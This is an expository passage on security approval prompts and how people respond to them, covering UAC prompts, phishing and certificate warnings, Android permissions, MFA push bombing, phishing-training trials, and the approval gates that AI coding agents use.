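In the first months after Vista's release, 50% of sessions had at least one prompt, where a session runs from login to logout or for 24 hours at most. By August 2008 this had fallen to 33%. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149, mainly because developers had rewritten software that never needed administrator rights. Fathi acknowledged that some of the drop would have happened anyway, since people install most of their software when a computer is new.

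The prompt changed the behavior of developers more clearly than that of the people answering it. Administrators on home computers approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update, and Fathi worried that they were clicking out of habit.

Like any approval rate, those figures don't measure how many harmful requests users approved. The rates may even have been too low. These users refused about one request in ten, so if one in a hundred was harmful, at least roughly nine in ten refusals blocked something harmless. Some users probably clicked "Cancel" because they had opened the wrong thing. The prompt helped them catch the mistake, but that has little to do with malicious software.

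In a laboratory test at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a User Account Control (UAC) prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

### Why Windows 7 asked less often

Windows itself caused about 40% of all the prompts. Users also got two prompts for some downloads, because Internet Explorer showed a security message just before UAC did. Microsoft could remove many of these prompts on its own, and it did so in Windows 7. The new default setting prompted users only when a program from outside Windows requested administrator rights. Windows approved most of its own components automatically, after checking that they had the right digital signature and were in a protected folder. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

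Fathi reasoned that people could pick out the critical prompts more easily if there were fewer pointless ones. This fits the low-prevalence effect, since removing harmless requests makes harmful ones a larger share of what remains. Microsoft also rewrote the prompt. In laboratory tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain in detail why they were seeing a prompt, up from 13%. This doesn't show that anyone refused more malicious programs.

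Users had been asking since Vista's test versions for a way to exempt programs they ran every day. Microsoft refused, and Russinovich explained that developers might have their installers add their own programs to the exemption list and then never fix them. The company was using the prompt partly to put pressure on developers. Herley's complaint about security advice applies here, because users lost time clicking through prompts caused by other people's bad software.

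### Why Microsoft didn't call it a security boundary

Russinovich describes the UAC prompt as a convenience that let people install programs without switching accounts. Without it, most would have switched to the administrator account once and stayed there. Microsoft had said since before Vista's release that blocking malicious software wasn't the prompt's main purpose, though its dimmed screen and choice between allowing and canceling made it look like a barrier.

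Vista's designers originally wanted a security boundary, Microsoft's term for an impermeable barrier, between programs with ordinary rights and programs with administrator rights. Microsoft dropped that goal for usability and compatibility with existing software.

The prompt couldn't show everything the user was agreeing to. It named the publisher only if the publisher had digitally signed the program. Many hadn't, and then the user saw just a file name. The prompt also didn't list the other code the program would load once it was running, so a user could read it carefully and still approve something harmful. Microsoft also let approved programs share settings with ordinary ones, because users expected their settings to work in both and separating them would have broken a lot of software.

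The label determined what Microsoft would treat as a fault. In a 2007 post quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature*, Russinovich wrote that "potential avenues of attack, regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". This position was convenient for Microsoft, but Russinovich was also acknowledging a limit that affects every approval gate. Malicious software could steal or delete a user's own files with ordinary rights, without needing approval.

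### Three causes of a wrong approval

Microsoft's usage data recorded what people clicked but not why. Someone who approves a harmful request may not have noticed the warning, may not have understood it, or may have had good reason to think it was a false alarm. Each cause has a different remedy. A bigger warning might help someone who didn't notice, but it only annoys someone who has correctly learned that such warnings are usually false alarms.

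In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) observed all three in a small experiment, which is the source of the phishing example in Cranor's framework. They told 60 people in Pittsburgh that they were studying online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy a box of paper clips from Amazon and something equally cheap from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a phishing message about an order while asking them to check their email for a confirmation. The link in the message led to a fake login page, where the browser displayed its warning.

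| Warning | Participants | Clicked a phishing link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning had no measurable benefit, mainly because people didn't notice it. Six of the ten participants dismissed it at least once without seeing it, because they were looking at the keyboard or the box they were typing in. Two of the six missed it on both fake sites.

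The active warnings blocked the page, so nobody could miss them. Their results differed partly because people understood one warning better than the other. Seventeen of the 20 Firefox users correctly said that the warning was about giving information to a fraudulent site, compared with 10 of the 19 people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning. One participant thought there was extra security "because the items were cheap and because they were international".

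But half of the Internet Explorer group also said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. They were probably thinking of Internet Explorer's similar page for certificate errors, which people had often seen on websites that turned out to be fine. "Oh, I always ignore those," said one participant. Another remembered the warning being a false positive every time. People who recognized a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it.

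These participants misjudged the page they saw, but their general rule was a good one. They had learned it from using Internet Explorer, which showed nearly the same page for a harmless misconfiguration as for a site built to steal passwords.

The groups were small, and Egelman and colleagues assigned people by the browser they already used rather than at random, so Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. The gap between zero out of 20 and nine out of 19 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it is less certain how much of it came from the warning's design.

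A warning can also protect people who don't understand the attack. About a third of those who obeyed the warnings still believed that the email was genuine and that leaving the fake site would cancel their order.

### Permissions on Android phones

Egelman's participants faced an actual attack, whereas phone users in the same period routinely agreed to app permissions. Before installing an Android app, users saw a list of what the app could do, such as sending text messages that cost money. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

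Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17% (about four people) looked at them while installing an app, and 42% didn't know permissions existed. With so few people in the laboratory, the close match with the survey is partly luck, but it suggests that survey respondents weren't exaggerating much.

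The unaware group had presumably accepted such lists many times. The phone showed the list on the screen where they confirmed the installation, which makes it an active message by Cranor's definition. So interrupting people doesn't guarantee that they notice the message. Interruption worked in the phishing study, where a warning suddenly replaced a page that people were trying to reach, but a screen that appears in the same form during every installation becomes a routine part of installing.

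Most people wouldn't have understood the permissions even if they had looked at them. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. This is the strongest evidence for the second cause, failure to understand. An app's request to read the phone's state, for example, doesn't show who would get the information or whether the app needs it, so users lack the facts they need to decide whether to allow it.

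### Certificate warnings and the trouble with laboratories

Certificate warnings are the clearest case of people expecting a false alarm. The browser usually can't distinguish an intercepted connection from one where the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly. By one estimate from the period, 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, asked 409 people online how they would respond to the warnings in three browsers, then watched 100 people meet them in a laboratory. Fewer than half of the survey respondents said they would go on to the site. The laboratory participants behaved quite differently, according to the figures in Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*:

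| Browser | Continued to their bank | Continued to a university library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

The share of people who continued past the warning differed by only five to ten percentage points between the bank site and the library catalog, which is at most a few people in groups of this size. Someone weighing the danger should be much more careful with a bank account. The browser made a much larger difference than the site. Firefox 2 used a dialog box that people could dismiss quickly, while Firefox 3 used a design close to the 2013 version, which took three clicks to get past.

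These percentages may not apply outside the laboratory. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample, 80% of Firefox users continued to the bank's site. But more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, some because they felt safe in a university laboratory and others because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of 57 participants continued past a certificate warning, but the figure was 36% among those who logged in with their own bank details instead of playing a role.

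Participants in a lab study of warnings are more likely to click through because they are doing a task for someone else on a computer they aren't responsible for. To learn how people respond to warnings on their own computers, researchers had to collect data from those computers.

### Twenty-five million warnings

In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 security warnings in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. The browsers automatically sent the data from users who had agreed to share it. A click-through means the user ignored the warning and continued to the site.

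| Warning | Click-through, Firefox | Click-through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people did not continue to the site. This result is hard to reconcile with the belief, common among security experts at the time, that users always click through warnings. It is also much stronger evidence than a laboratory study with a few dozen participants.

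The top two rows are more informative than Microsoft's 89% because both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that contained almost no harmless sites. Nearly every click-through was therefore a visit to a dangerous site, so the click-through rate is close to the rate at which the warnings failed. Between 77% and 93% of these warnings kept the user off the site.

This miss rate doesn't predict how often people would miss harmful requests at an approval gate where most requests are harmless. When almost every warning is true, a person can obey all of them without reading them and almost never be wrong. These browser users rarely had to tell safe from harmful, as people must when they answer a UAC prompt. The data does show that people will give up something they wanted to do when a warning is rare, blunt and nearly always right.

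Technical skill didn't reliably help. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 34.8% of its phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. Ignoring the malware warnings may have been sensible, since little malicious software targets Linux, but Linux offers no protection against typing a password into a fake site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident, or more curious about a blocked site.

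### Why Chrome's certificate warning did so badly

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users, a gap of 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt examined five possible causes and found that design did not explain the whole gap, because some of it came from differences in what each browser counted.

Chrome didn't let users click through certificate errors on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These blocked pages made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox, and the click-through rates exclude them. If users would have been more cautious on those sites, the exclusion raised Chrome's rate, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' rates.

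Firefox also remembered exceptions. Suppose a user leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox warns the user once about each site and records one click-through out of two, or 50%. Chrome warns on every visit and records nine out of ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. Repeated warnings about a familiar site may also have made Chrome users pay less attention to warnings about new ones, in which case part of the gap reflected a real difference in behavior.

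Appearance probably contributed too, since Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and put the word "untrusted" in the title. Demographic differences between the two browsers' users seem to account for only a few percentage points of the gap, because they would also have affected the malware and phishing warnings, where the gap was much smaller.

The number of clicks mattered less than designers had expected. Chrome had a higher click-through rate than Firefox for certificate warnings, which took one click to get past in Chrome and three in Firefox, but also for malware warnings, which took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide when they first see a warning, and that extra clicks only delay them. Their study wasn't designed to test this. *Experimenting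 At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports Google's follow-up experiment on six versions of Chrome's certificate warning.

Chrome explained the type of error in the main text of its warning, and users' responses varied by type. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognized issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. An expired certificate may surprise users because it often appears on a site that was working the week before. A site with an unrecognized issuer produces the warning on every visit, so users who had been there before without trouble had some reason to continue.

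Chrome users clicked through common certificate warnings faster than rare ones. Unrecognized issuers caused 56% of the warnings, and about half of the click-throughs on these came within 1.7 seconds. The equivalent time for expired certificates, which were much rarer, was 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this difference as a sign of warning fatigue. The results are consistent with that, but three kinds of error are weak evidence for a trend, and the errors differ in more than how common they are.

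Almost nobody looked for more information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and none of the recorded Firefox users opened "Technical Details". Any fact that users need to make the decision therefore has to be in the main text. People who opened Firefox's last dialog unticked the box for remembering the exception 21.3% of the time. In those cases they accepted the risk once but chose not to make the exception permanent, a sign of care that click-through rates don't measure.

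The study has limitations. The Firefox certificate figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% from week to week, perhaps because well-known sites sometimes loaded advertisements from dangerous ones and users trusted the site over the warning. People who agree to share their data may also be less cautious than average, in which case the true click-through rates would be even lower.

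### Habituation in the scanner

Most of these researchers blamed habituation at some point, but they inferred it from clicks. A quick click could also come from someone who was in a hurry or already knew the answer. When a person sees the same picture repeatedly, the brain areas that process it respond less each time. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, wanted to observe this weakening response itself, so they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a stand-in for activity.

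In the group's first scanner experiment, published in 2015, activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply when participants saw a warning for the second time, and continued to fall with later showings. Repetition alone was enough to cause this decline, since participants had not been trained to ignore warnings or experienced false alarms.

A single session in a scanner can't show whether habituation lasts from one day to the next. If attention recovers overnight, a prompt that appears a few times a day might do little damage. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) measured participants' brain activity and eye movements together over five days. Attention recovered only partly between days, so it fell steeply over the working week. Eye movements followed the same pattern, which is useful to other researchers because an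 eye tracker is far cheaper than a scanner.

The brain processes anything familiar with less effort, though, so a person whose brain responds less to a warning may still recognize it at a glance and obey it. Participants in the scanner also had nothing at stake. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a field experiment in which people received permission warnings over three weeks. The share of warnings they obeyed fell substantially. The field experiment is the most important part of the series because it links the scanner result to behavior.

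### Warnings that change their appearance

Polymorphic warnings are meant to counter the brain's weaker response to pictures it has seen before. They keep the same message but change their look from one showing to the next, for instance with a different color or a slight movement. People's attention to polymorphic warnings held up much better than their attention to ordinary ones throughout the five days in the scanner. In the three-week field experiment, people who received polymorphic warnings also became less obedient, but much more slowly, and they were still obeying most of the warnings at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's own summary, reports a 20% gain in attention and obedience.

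That is a good result for a cosmetic change, but it addresses only one of the three causes. People who don't know what a permission allows won't learn it from a new color. And if a warning is nearly always false, the effort of examining it properly every time may outweigh the harm it prevents, as in Herley's arithmetic.

Polymorphic warnings also conflict somewhat with the trusted path, because a prompt that looks different every day gives users less of a fixed appearance to recognize. None of these experiments tested whether polymorphic warnings are harder to tell from fakes.

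### Warnings that people have learned to ignore elsewhere

The Internet Explorer users who "recognized" a phishing warning had become habituated to a different message. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, found signs of habituation on a much larger scale. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog, in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. Fewer people agreed when the request was polite or when the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary. The effect of politeness surprised them, because social psychology research had found that it makes people more willing to agree.

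They explain this as a habit learned from license agreements, the long legal texts that a user must accept before installing a program. The more a dialog resembled a license agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. A polite question looked less like one, so people stopped to consider it.

The sample is very large, but the researchers varied the dialog, not how many license agreements each person had seen, so they only inferred that earlier agreements had trained people to accept. A simpler explanation is that people learned from the button's voluntary wording that they could say no, and some preferred to. The experiment shows how easily presentation can change people's answers, but agreeing to this dialog wasn't a mistake, unlike agreeing on the phishing pages.

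*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether getting used to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. In an online experiment, people saw a frequent notification unrelated to security and then a single security warning. Those who had become used to the notification paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it, although they had never seen it before. The effect was stronger the more the two looked alike. The researchers also ruled out general tiredness as the cause.

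Microsoft could cut the number of UAC prompts, but it could not control how many similar dialogs other companies' software showed. Even when a security prompt appears only once a year, people may answer it the way they have learned to answer other dialogs that look like it.

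## Fewer prompts, better prompts and more training, 2009 to 2025

In 2009, Microsoft responded to habituation by showing fewer User Account Control prompts. Over the next fifteen years, other companies also tried asking less often, while some redesigned their prompts or trained people to answer them better. Several ran controlled experiments on thousands or millions of people, so it's possible to compare how well these changes worked.

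### Asking at the moment of use

Until 2015, Android showed people an app's all-or-nothing list of permissions before they had used the app. Felt and colleagues noted in their 2012 study that the list could draw on 134 permissions.

For the more sensitive permissions, Android 6.0 replaced the install-time list with runtime permissions. An app now asks for access to the microphone, for example, while it is running, and the user can refuse and still keep the app. Users who have just tapped a button to record a voice message know why the request appeared, while a request in the middle of a card game gives them reason to be suspicious.

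For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) paid 1,719 people in ten countries and territories to keep a logging app on their own phones for 30 days. They made 36,152 permission decisions and refused 16.7% of requests. They installed 72,214 apps, so they made about one decision for every two installations, whereas the old system showed a permissions screen at every installation.

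What participants expected when a request appeared mattered more than what they had expected when they installed the app. After some of the decisions, the logging app asked participants whether they had expected the request. They had refused 26.9% of the unexpected requests and 12.2% of the expected ones. Cao and colleagues also recorded participants' expectations at installation, and by that measure the refusal rates were 14.2% for unexpected requests and 10.2% for expected ones. Participants often refused because they didn't use the feature or because they thought the app shouldn't need the permission. Those are sensible reasons, but few people could have known at installation that they would apply.

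Participants still granted 73% of the requests they hadn't expected. Nobody knows how many of those were harmful, but people don't usually seem to refuse a request just because it surprises them.

Cao and colleagues also found that people refused 7.1% of requests when the app had first explained why it wanted the permission, compared with 15.4% when it hadn't. But the 7.1% excludes some refusals. Some apps show the explanation in their own box with a "Not Now" button, and if the user presses it, the app never makes the official request. The researchers identified 540 of these early refusals, against 1,804 explained requests that went ahead. Including them would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%. That figure is rough because some of the 540 may be repeats, but explanations may mostly have moved refusals to an earlier screen. Cao and colleagues also cite an analysis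 of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

Android later offered more choices than yes and no, and there was demand for them. In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) report that people questioned just after answering a prompt were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. Users may have granted the other 10% reluctantly. In the study by Cao and colleagues, people would have preferred a temporary permission in 24% of cases. Android 10 let users allow location access only while they were using the app, and two-thirds of location grants on that version had this restriction. Android 11 added permissions that last for one use. A restricted permission limits the damage from a mistaken approval, even if the user never read the prompt.

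### Silencing requests that most people refuse

Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, such as news alerts, that appear even when the site is closed. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) reports that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020. Users granted about one in ten on desktop computers and one in five on Android phones, where they couldn't continue browsing until they answered.

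Most of these prompts interrupted people needlessly. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people made twice as many errors when a message interrupted them during a task as when it arrived between tasks.

Google designed a quieter request, a small crossed-out bell that users could ignore or click to turn notifications on. Chrome showed it on websites whose requests people very rarely accepted, and to users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. In a test on more than 40 million users, the quiet version reduced unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% and changed the share of requests granted by less than 5%.

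The change also put pressure on developers, as User Account Control had done. According to the Chromium Blog, a website could get the ordinary prompt back once its acceptance rate improved, for instance after its developer found a better way to ask.

The original rules missed many of the unwanted requests. The rule for unpopular websites covered at most about 3% of notification requests. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in which a model on the user's device decides when to show the quiet prompt.

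Software can make this decision fairly safely because ignoring the bell means "no", so if the model is wrong, somebody misses a few notifications. The same method is riskier at an approval gate where people say yes to nearly everything, because software that gave the usual answer would approve requests, and its mistakes would let harmful actions through.

### Chrome's new certificate warning

Google couldn't make certificate warnings much rarer by itself, because website owners caused many of the errors, but it could redesign the warning page. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) aimed to help users understand the warning or, failing that, to get them to obey it.

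A user who understood the warning would know that the possible attacker was on the network between their computer and the website, and that the danger was to their data on that site. They would also know that a false alarm was less likely on a well-run site such as a bank's.

The old warning was headed "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" The new heading was "Your connection is not private", and the text said that attackers might be trying to steal things like passwords or credit card details. This lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. The new page also had a bright blue button for leaving, while users who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" to find a plain gray link. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because even people who don't read the text can see which choice the designers recommend.

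In the summer of 2014, they randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to different combinations of the old and new text and design. Each combination appeared in 4,000 to 4,700 warnings.

| Text | Design | Users who obeyed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gray design added another 26 points. When Google released that version to everyone, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement didn't depend on novelty. Users also had few opportunities to become habituated, since most saw no more than one certificate warning a month.

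The new text hardly improved understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 responses to online surveys about the wording. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking your email might put malicious software on your computer or let a hacker read your email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the second answer, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text, but random guessing would give 50%. When asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, most people chose "All of the above", which wrongly included documents on their own computer, whichever browser's text they had read. They did better on false alarms, rating an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site, but the new text didn't improve that either.

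Google nearly doubled obedience to the warning in the experiment without teaching people much about the threat. It is harder to tell whether this made them safer, because Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks. If most were false alarms, as earlier research suggests, most of the extra people who turned back were avoiding harmless websites. The miss rate probably fell, but the false refusal rate almost certainly rose.

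Google could reasonably accept that trade because leaving a website usually does little harm, while continuing could expose a bank account. The designers had already decided which answer was better, and the blue button made that answer easy to choose. The same button could just as easily lead people to "Allow", so opinionated design helps users only when the designers have chosen the right answer.

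Browser makers also have a commercial reason not to be too strict. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), about a similar redesign in Firefox, lists keeping users from switching browsers as one of the business goals. Felt and colleagues also worried that users who missed the "Advanced" link might open the site in a different browser, with no warning at all. They watched Chrome's help forum and saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the link.

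### Login requests and the Uber breach

Many employers use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password. In one common version, the user presses "Approve" on a phone notification. This is an approval gate, and the account's owner is the reviewer.

In September 2022 an attacker got through such a gate at Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware had infected a contractor's personal device, and the attacker had probably bought the contractor's Uber password on the dark web. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. SC Magazine reported that Uber blamed Lapsus$, a hacking group that had also breached Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta that year.

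The contractor had given the right answer several times, but a refusal didn't stop the attacker from asking again. If a person wrongly approves a request with probability m, the chance of at least one wrong approval in n requests is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a 2% chance of error per request, 50 requests give the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one mistaken approval. This assumes that the errors are independent and the chance of error stays the same, but in practice it may well rise as the person gets tired or decides the notifications must be a fault. The attacker chose the number of requests here, whereas in most of the approval gates discussed so far it depended on how much work people had to do.

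*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls this technique "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing" and recommends number matching as an interim remedy. The login screen shows a number, which the user must type into the phone to approve the login. If an attacker is logging in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't have it and can't approve the login with a careless tap.

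Number matching works better than a sterner message because approval requires evidence that the person has seen the real login screen. An attacker could still persuade the user over the phone to type in a number, or a fake website could show the user a number from the real one. For this reason, CISA (2022) ranks number matching below phishing-resistant MFA and recommends it to organizations that can't switch immediately.

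The phishing-resistant methods that CISA recommends include the FIDO/WebAuthn standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Publishes Multi-Factor Authentication Guidelines to Tackle Phishing*. Under this standard, the user's phone, computer or a small hardware key creates a pair of cryptographic keys for each website. The website keeps the public key, and the private one stays on the device. To log in:

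1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. The browser passes it to the device together with the website's real address.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address and uses it to sign the challenge.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

A fake bank site has a different address from the real one, even if the two look alike, so the device has no key for it and the login fails. The user may still have to touch the device or enter a PIN, but doesn't have to judge whether the page is genuine. An attacker with a stolen password also can't send repeated requests to the user's phone if the company has turned off the older login methods. The method protects only the login, so the user can still make an unwise payment afterwards.

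Where companies still use notifications, an unexpected request may mean that an employee's password has been stolen, because the system sends the request only after somebody has entered the correct password. *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), from the Western Australian government's WA SOC, repeats CISA's advice that employees should report denied requests and that security staff should investigate them. If the security team changes the password after the first report, the attacker can't keep using the old one to send requests. CISA also still recommends training employees to recognize and report these attacks.

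### Training employees to spot phishing

Companies often send their staff simulated phishing emails. In embedded training, anyone who falls for one immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. The idea is appealing because people get the lesson when it is most relevant, and early laboratory studies found that it helped.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly selected people. Only half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password.

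The training group did worse. Its members clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the other group, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155. Each group received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence for their explanation. Reading the page was voluntary, so the experiment didn't test compulsory training.

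In the larger trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, who saw only an error page when they clicked. The training pages were either plain text or made people answer questions, and they used either general examples or the email that had just fooled the employee.

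This time, training helped slightly. Across the ten emails, an average of about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. At those rates, an email to all 19,789 employees would get about 2,400 clicks with training and 2,700 without it. The email's content mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

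More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In earlier laboratory studies, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. Supporters' best reply to the trials is that people can't learn much from a lesson they close immediately. Ho and colleagues found some support for this view. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than employees who saw interactive training but hadn't completed it.

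People who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because completing the plain-text training brought no such benefit. But the interactive version required people to answer every question, and a smaller share finished it, so those who did may have been an even more careful group. To separate the effect of the lesson from the carefulness of the people who finish it, a trial would have to get a random half of employees to complete it.

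Making training compulsory doesn't look promising on the evidence so far. The hospital also required a separate security course every year, and employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, though this comparison wasn't randomized.

Supporters of training can also point to two studies cited by Ho and colleagues. One found that, among 7,089 Korean organizations, those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. The other, of 19,000 employees at one company, found a benefit from embedded training. Neither study assigned training at random, and a company that invests in training probably invests in other security too. A later, smaller experiment by Lain's group found a small benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder.

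### Warnings and reports at the same company

Lain and colleagues tested two other measures in their 15-month experiment, and both did better than training. For two-thirds of participants, the company added a warning to the simulated phishing emails. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a longer one with specific reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings wasn't statistically significant.

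A two-thirds reduction is far larger than any in the training trials, but warnings on real emails would probably have a smaller effect. The company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so they were never false alarms. A real email filter would also flag some harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the experiment. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. On average, 68% of reports were accurate. Software sorted the reports, leaving the IT department only about one or two a day to handle.

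Schneier doubted training because an attacker may need only one click. When employees report suspicious emails, a single report may alert the company to the attack. If the company can then remove the email from everyone else's inbox, it no longer needs every employee to be vigilant every time, though someone may still click before the first report arrives.

### Which repairs rely less on vigilance

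The repairs differ most in what happens when a person isn't paying attention, and some make the inattentive response safer. If they ignore Chrome's quiet bell, the website doesn't get permission. If they click the most obvious button on the certificate warning, they leave the site. A careless tap can't approve a login that uses number matching, and a phishing-resistant key won't work on a fake website, however convincing it looks.

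Plainer certificate text, longer email warnings and embedded training all rely on people reading more and judging better. In the experiments, the first two had no clear effect on behavior, and training ranged from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. All three are poor substitutes for a safer default, although a few minutes of training may still be worthwhile if it gets more people to report attacks.

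Runtime permissions fall in between. Android prompts people at a better moment and lets them limit what they grant, but someone who taps "Allow" without reading still gives the app access. No design can make the safe answer automatic, because the right answer depends on what the person wants the app to do, which only that person can say. A map needs the user's location, while a flashlight app doesn't unless the user wants it to show local weather.

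## AI agents adopt the approval prompt, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an Android app, which requests the user's location at a point its developer chose in advance, an AI agent works out its requests as it goes. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test may be asked twenty minutes later to approve a command that nobody had in mind at the start. Most companies that sell agents handled this as Microsoft had handled installers, with a prompt that holds the action until the user allows it.

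### From a goal to a command

An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, which turns some of that text into actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how the two work together in a coding agent:

1. The user starts the agent in a project folder and types a goal, such as "fix the failing test".
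2. The harness sends the goal to the model, with descriptions of the available tools.
3. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as reading a file or running a command.
4. The harness checks the tool call against its rules, then allows it, blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt.
5. If the rules or the user allow the call, the harness carries it out with the user's own rights on the computer.
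6. The harness sends the result back to the model, which makes another tool call or finishes.

A session can repeat steps 3 to 6 hundreds of times.

Some tool calls are easier to check than others. Harnesses have built-in tools for common jobs such as editing a file, and a call to the file-editing tool names the file that will change. Agents can also use the shell, a text interface that can run almost any program on the computer. For a shell command, the harness and the reviewer have only the command's text to check.

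### Where products put the gate

Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became popular in the spring of 2023, prompted users to type "y" before each command. It also had a "continuous mode" that skipped the prompt. Many later agents have offered versions of both.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Other companies drew the line elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules that six coding agents apply to their built-in file tools:

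| Agent | Files in the project folder | Files outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Blocks |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Blocks |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |

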